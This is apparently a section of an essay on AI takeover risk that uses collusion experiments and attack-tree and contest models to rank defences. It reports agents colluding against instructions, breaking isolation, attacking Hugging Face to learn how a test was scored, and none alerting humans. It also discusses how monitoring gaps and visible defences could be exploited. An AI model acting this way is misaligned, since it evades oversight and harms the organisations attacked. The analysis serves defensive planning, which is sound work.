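Copies of one model share their weights but don't always behave identically. In *More than Independent*, Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026) gave copies a four-question quiz in which each copy had only half the answers. The copies could all write on a wiki, but it had no search function or page list, so a copy could read another's answer only by guessing the page's exact title. The instructions banned sharing answers and did not mention that the other players were copies.

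The collusion rate was the share of opportunities in which a copy found and used an answer it lacked. Across five models, it averaged 17% with two copies and 56% with 128. The game is close to best-shot because a copy needs only one helpful page. If h copies know an answer, and each has an independent chance π of having posted it where a copy that needs it looks, the chance of finding it is 1 − (1 − π)^h. A fuller version of this formula, based only on how pairs behaved, predicted the rate for groups of up to 16 with a median error of 2 percentage points. In larger groups, most models colluded more than predicted, partly because some copies responded to what others had already written.

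Mixing models also weakened coordination in the experiment. Two copies of Qwen3-8B chose the same title 30% of the time, and two copies of Gemma 3 27B did so 64% of the time, but one copy of each matched only about 5% of the time. In a group with four copies of each, the two models behaved much like two separate groups of four. The two-groups row in the table may therefore be a better starting point for models from two developers than the row for ten independent systems.

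The quiz is very different from a takeover, and collusion depended heavily on the model and its instructions. In groups of 16, copies of Claude Opus 4.6 never colluded when the instructions banned sharing, but they colluded at 55% of opportunities when Tan and colleagues removed the ban. Across 14 models, more capable ones did not collude more. Systems that can message each other don't need to guess page titles, so collusion between different models could be much easier outside the experiment.

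METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a real case in which agents communicated. In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a hacking test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. One agent started an unauthorised message board, which about 1,200 agents used. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the test was scored. It took only one agent to start the board, and agents that arrived later found a group already at work.

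METR noticed no free riding. Agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some risked failing their own task by running experiments so that others could learn from the results. They also assigned one another roles, which is difficult for copies that can't communicate. About 95% of the agents ran the same internal model, so the case is strong evidence that copies can cooperate at scale, but it provides little evidence about systems from different developers.

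Several features of the test made cooperation easier. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and some believed they had already ruined their chances, so they had little to lose by helping. An OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, and warned that their analysis may have made the cooperation look more impressive than it was.

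The attack could go ahead without every agent, but it would stay secret only if none of them reported it. One agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part, but the others continued. A single report to a person might have stopped them, yet METR found no agent that tried to alert anyone and at most six that considered it. If each of the 1,200 agents had an independent 0.5% chance of reporting, there was only about a 0.2% chance that none would. Either the chance of reporting was lower than that or the agents' decisions were closely linked. Some agents saw no way to reach a person, so their silence doesn't show what they would have done if reporting had been easy.

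Systems with rival goals would have more reason to report one another, since exposing a competitor's plan could protect their own position. This makes a plan harder to keep secret when many systems know about it. Rivalry may also make attempts by a single system more likely, as in Sotala's example of systems that rebel early because they fear a rival. Rivals could still cooperate if they agreed on how to divide the gains and trusted each other to keep the agreement, but an agreement that needs every party fails if the one that values it least withdraws.

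## Choosing defences

A plan that needs ten AI systems fails if one of them withdraws, but if any one of the ten could carry it out alone, people have to stop them all. The same applies to routes such as money, hacking and persuasion. Defenders have to close every route if any one would be enough (an OR gate), but only one if the plan needs them all (an AND gate).

Takeover needs all five stages, so people who could reliably prevent one stage would be safe from the plan even if they could not prevent the other four. To find the easiest way to stop a plan, an analyst has to work out which combinations of steps, if blocked, would make it fail.

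### Reading blocking sets off a tree

A blocking set contains at least one step from every minimal attack, so preventing all the steps in the set defeats every minimal attack. Engineers call the smallest such sets minimal path sets. *BFL* (2022), which presents a formal language for querying fault trees, gives an example with two minimal cut sets, each a pair of events, that have no event in common. Picking one event from each pair gives the four minimal path sets.

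*How hard can it be?* (2024) describes the break-in stage of a real hacking campaign called Wocao. The attackers could exploit either of two software flaws, or they could obtain valid login details and connect through the organisation's remote-access system. There were therefore three minimal attacks, one for each flaw and one that combined the login details with the connection. To block them all, the defender has to fix both flaws and either protect the login details or secure the connection. Every blocking set has to include the step of any one-step attack, which is a good reason to deal with the shortest attacks first.

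The invented two-stage plan has six steps. Three are alternative ways of obtaining computing power, any of which is enough, and the other three are all required to run the industrial site. Preventing any one of the site requirements stops the plan, so each is a minimal blocking set by itself. The only other minimal blocking set is all three ways of obtaining computing power.

For a larger tree, the analyst can change every AND gate to an OR gate and every OR gate to an AND gate, then list the minimal attacks on the new tree, called the dual. These attacks are the blocking sets of the original tree. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) uses the dual this way to find minimal path sets.

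Workarounds also change blocking sets. If the system could pay the site's staff enough that it didn't need to persuade them, persuasion would not be in any minimal blocking set, and training the staff to resist manipulation would not help block the plan.

Preventing a step may take several measures. In an example from *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (2025), an AND gate joins two defences, and an attacker who faces only one of them behaves exactly as if there were none. Monitoring an AI system probably works the same way, because an alert stops nothing unless someone with the authority to act reads it.

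A larger blocking set can be easier to put in place than the smallest one. One step might be almost impossible to prevent, while three others need only routine precautions. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) describes methods from 2010 onwards for choosing the best set of countermeasures, with or without probabilities for the steps.

### The price of holding every route

Contest models put rough numbers on the reversal. In *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, a defender with budget X faces an attacker with budget Y over n routes, and the attacker needs to win only one. The defender's chance of holding all of them is

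- X/(2nY) if X is less than nY;
- 1 − nY/(2X) otherwise.

With equal budgets and three routes, this gives the defender the one-in-six chance of success mentioned earlier. If the attacker needs all three routes, the two sides swap roles, and the defender succeeds five times in six.

| Structure | Defender's chance with equal budgets | Defender's budget for a 90% chance, as a multiple of the attacker's |
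|---|---|---|
| One route | 1/2 | 5 |
| Three routes, attacker needs any one | 1/6 | 15 |
| Three routes, attacker needs all | 5/6 | 1.7 |

A defender who wants a 90% chance of stopping the plan therefore has to spend nine times as much against the OR gate as against the AND gate. With n routes, the ratio is n², because each extra route helps the side that needs only one and hurts the side that needs them all.

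These figures depend on strong assumptions. Whoever spends more on a route always wins it, ties go to the defender, and all routes are equally exposed. Each side has to stay within its budget only on average, so it can spend more at some times and less at others. Each side chooses without seeing what the other has done. The defender's best strategy is to draw a random amount and spend it equally on every route, while the attacker's is to put everything into one route chosen at random.

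Real defences are often fixed and visible, which makes them weaker. The same article analyses defences that the attacker can observe before choosing how much to spend. When there is a single route and both sides have equal budgets, a defender with a fixed, visible defence has practically no chance of stopping the attack, compared with a 50% chance if it can vary its spending unseen. To have a 90% chance, it needs ten times the attacker's budget if its defence is fixed and visible, but only five times if it can vary its spending unseen. An AI system that has read its developer's security policy may have this advantage, so there is a case for keeping some details of monitoring secret and changing them unpredictably.

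In practice, the side that spends more doesn't always win. In *Asymmetric Conflict* (2007), Clark and Konrad studied a contest in which higher spending only improves the odds of winning. They found that a defender's net benefit falls to zero when there are many fronts, even if the defender has an advantage on each.

*Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2010) gives the formulas for this contest, in which each side decides how much to spend. Suppose success is worth 9 to the defender and 1 to the attacker. The defender then wins each front 90% of the time, so it holds all of them 73% of the time with three fronts and 35% with ten. Its expected gain, minus what it spends, is 7.3 with one front, 4.6 with three and zero with ten. With still more fronts, the defender sometimes does best to spend nothing and concede.

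Uncertain outcomes also make the attacker target all routes with equal force instead of concentrating on one. A defender should therefore not assume that an attack on one route leaves the others safe, or that an attacker who has tried only one will keep to it.

New methods of attack have a larger effect when the defender has many targets. *Weakest-Link Attacker-Defender Games With Multiple Attack Technologies* (Arce, Kovenock and Roberson, 2012) models a terrorist group that can use conventional attacks or suicide attacks, which deliver more force for the same resources but come only in whole units. The group attacks at most one target and varies its method, so the government has to prepare for both methods at every target. The paper's measure of relative strength multiplies the attacker's maximum force by the number of targets. If a new technique gave an AI system the equivalent of 50 extra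 units of force on whichever of three routes it chose, the defender would need about 150 extra units to keep the same relative position.

Arce and colleagues suggest that governments place less emphasis on any individual attack, because treating one successful attack as total defeat gives the attacker part of its advantage. Defenders against AI takeover can't simply decide that losing one route doesn't matter, but they can sometimes limit the consequences, for instance by requiring two independent approvals where one used to be enough.

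### Weakening a route

Most defences make a route less likely to work without closing it. Suppose again that each of three independent routes has a 0.3 chance of working.

| Measure | Chance of passing an OR gate | Chance of passing an AND gate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 0.027 |
| Halve the chance on one route | 0.584 | 0.0135 |
| Close one route | 0.51 | 0 |
| Halve the chance on all three routes | 0.386 | 0.0034 |

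If a plan needs every route to succeed, halving one route's chance of success halves the plan's chance. If any one route is enough, the same change lowers the plan's chance by only about a ninth. To halve it, defenders would have to cut the chance on every route from 0.3 to about 0.12.

Looking at each stage separately can give the opposite impression, because the OR result falls by 0.073 and the AND result by only 0.0135. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* mentions Birnbaum importance, an engineering measure that captures this difference. It is how much the overall chance changes per unit of change in one step's chance. Here it is 0.7² = 0.49 for a route under the OR gate and 0.3² = 0.09 for one under the AND gate, so it seems to favour defending the OR stage.

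The plan needs both the OR stage and the AND stage to succeed, so their chances multiply. If the six steps are independent, the whole plan has a 0.657 × 0.027 = 0.0177 chance of success. Halving one step's chance in the AND stage lowers that to 0.0089, while halving one in the OR stage lowers it only to 0.0158. Analysts should therefore calculate each step's importance for the whole plan, because an AND stage can be the best place to intervene even when it already looks unlikely to succeed.

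Weakening one route under an OR gate is even less useful against a strong system. If each route has a 0.8 chance of success, as for the strong system in the earlier common-factor example, halving one route's chance lowers the OR result only from 99.2% to 97.6%. Under an AND gate, halving one route's chance still halves the result, however strong the system is.

### Pushing the attack elsewhere

A system that can choose its route will react to defences. Suppose a stage takes 40 units of effort using money, 25 using hacking or 60 using persuasion, and any one is enough. If defenders make hacking take 20 more units, it takes 45 and the system switches to money at 40. The effort needed to pass the stage rises by only 15, and more cyber defence won't raise it further until the money route becomes harder too. If the stage required all three routes (an AND gate), the total would rise by the full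 20, from 125 to 145.

To raise the easiest route to 60, defenders would have to add 35 to hacking and 20 to money, a total of 55 for a gain of 35. Above 60, each further unit of gain requires adding a unit to all three routes. Because attackers can switch routes, improvements to the easiest route yield progressively less gain per unit added.

Displacement is less of a problem if the system can't use the alternatives. The skilled hacker in the opening example can't pass the computing stage by earning money or persuading people, so making hacking too hard is enough to stop it. But this defence relies on the system being weak at those other two skills, and a new model could be better at them.

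Pushing a system towards another route can be useful even if it makes the current stage of the plan only slightly harder. Someone who receives a suspicious request can report it, whereas nobody may notice a quiet break-in. If persuasion is more likely to expose the plan, driving the system from hacking to persuasion could make the plan easier to stop at a later stage.

### Covering several routes at once

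Defenders can avoid displacement by adding a requirement that applies to every route. Suppose the system must also pass a new, independent check and has a 50% chance of doing so. The OR result falls from 0.657 to 0.329, which is lower than the 0.386 that defenders would get by halving the chance on every route separately. In the tree, an AND gate joins the check to the whole OR gate.

Few measures work against every plan. For example, identity checks can make it harder to rent computers, spend stolen money through a bank and hire people under a false name, but they do nothing against a system that runs on stolen machines and needs no money.

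Kovenock and Roberson's 2010 survey describes an "infrastructure investment", which gives every front the same extra protection at once. This is cheaper than protecting n fronts separately if one unit of it costs less than n units of ordinary protection. With three routes, a shared measure is therefore worth up to three times the price of an equally effective measure on one route, provided all three need the protection.

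Defences that people can move between routes have a similar advantage. Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn (2026), in *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game*, modelled a defender with some resources that work against only one type of attack and others that work against several. Any one type of attack can defeat the defender. They solved the case of two attack types exactly. For five types, their upper and lower limits on the defender's chance of success were almost identical in numerical tests, but they have not proved that the limits always match.

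In their comparison, the attacker has 3 units for the heavier attack and 1 for the lighter one. A flexible defensive unit is 80% as good as a specialist against the heavier attack and fully effective against the lighter one. Suppose the defender has 1 specialist against the heavier attack and 3 other units. If those 3 work only against the lighter attack, the defender has a 15% chance of success. If they are flexible, moving about half of them to the heavier attack is best and raises the chance to 25%. With 6 specialists instead of 1, the chance is 58% whether or not the other 3 units are flexible, because the heavier attack already meets enough resistance.

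Flexibility is therefore most valuable where specialist defences are thin. In an AI company, a flexible resource might be an investigation team that can follow up a strange payment, an unexplained login or a manipulative message. In the model, the defender is assumed to divide its resources in the right proportions, so a team that always ends up working on computer security would lose much of the benefit.

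### Where to defend first

The calculations favour measures at stages that need several routes and measures that affect all routes at once. Kovenock and Roberson (2017), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, give a way to estimate how strongly the calculations favour the first kind. In their model, one side must win every group of targets, which takes all the targets in some groups and only one in others. Each target it must win adds 1 to its exposure, and a group of n targets of which it needs only one adds 1/n.

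In the two-stage plan, the AI system has to win both groups. The industrial site adds 3 to its exposure and the computing stage adds 1/3. The model's formulas imply that defenders should target the site 90% of the time and the computing stage 10%, and divide their average spending in the same proportions. At the site they should contest one route, chosen at random, but at the computing stage they have to contest all three. This division assumes that a unit of defence costs the same everywhere and that the side spending more on a route always wins it.

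By the same reasoning, people should try to preserve existing AND gates. For example, keeping people in military positions where their refusal could stop an operation may be easier than protecting a fully automated force against every way of gaining control of it.

There are good reasons not to put everything into the later stages, though. A system that reaches them has been strong enough to get through every earlier defence, and may already have money, computers and allies. Coups are often over within days, so late defences have to be ready before anyone sees the threat. Even if they work, the attempt may cause great harm before it fails, whereas stopping the plan early avoids the fight.

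An analyst may also mistake an OR gate for an AND gate. Suppose an analyst is 70% sure that a stage needs all three routes and sees a 30% chance that any one is enough. If each route has a 0.3 chance of success, the average chance of passing the stage is 0.7 × 0.027 + 0.3 × 0.657 = 0.216. Halving the chance on one route lowers this to 0.185, a cut of about 15% instead of the 50% expected from an AND gate. Halving it on all three lowers the average to 0.118, a cut of 45%. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the gate is an OR. Greater uncertainty about a gate therefore strengthens the case for covering every route.

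Defending an early stage can be cheaper even though it has more routes to block. If blocking one route costs 2 at the computing stage and 10 at the industrial site, blocking all three computing routes costs 6, which is less than blocking one route at the industrial site. An early stage can also contain a step that every route requires. For example, protecting a private model's weights blocks every way of obtaining computing power at once, unless a public model would be enough for the system.

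Defenders should probably look first for cheap measures that cover every early route, then protect at least one later-stage requirement that has no obvious substitute. They shouldn't spend heavily on one branch of an OR gate unless that branch is much easier than the others or they have good evidence that the system can't use the rest.

### Some measures from 2025 and 2026

Several measures described earlier fit this scheme. The classifications are inferences, and the developers did not choose the measures with takeover attack trees in mind.

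| Measure | What it makes harder | Position in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing Claude from the human attackers that Anthropic reported in 2025 | Every part of their campaign that relied on Claude | A shared step |
| Giving Mythos Preview only to selected organisations (2026) | Outsiders' use of the model for hacking | One branch of an OR gate |
| Paying for a search for software flaws with Mythos Preview (2026) | Breaking into widely used software | One branch of an OR gate |
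| METR's examination of agents inside four AI companies (2026) | Running a rogue deployment unnoticed | A required step while there are few copies |
| Cutting live web access for Anthropic's internal evaluations (2026) | Renting, stealing or asking outsiders for computers during a test | Nearly every branch of an OR gate |

Cutting web access comes closest to blocking every route, since a model without it can't rent a server, break into one or write to a stranger who might lend one. But the model could still try to persuade the company's own staff. The measure also applies only to evaluations, so agents that do ordinary work inside the company need separate limits.

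The attackers used Claude throughout their campaign, so withdrawing their access could disrupt it more than fixing any single flaw they exploited. This would be much less effective against attackers who could switch to an open-weight model, because either model would then be enough for that step (an OR gate).

The two measures involving Mythos Preview act on the cyber route. They may be well worth having against human criminals who depend on hacking, but an AI system with enough money or willing helpers could use those instead. Restricting access to the model also doesn't limit what the model could do inside Anthropic.

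METR's work makes concealment harder, but examinations every few months leave long gaps. Besides finding a rogue deployment, the company has to shut down every copy before the agents can spread beyond its computers.
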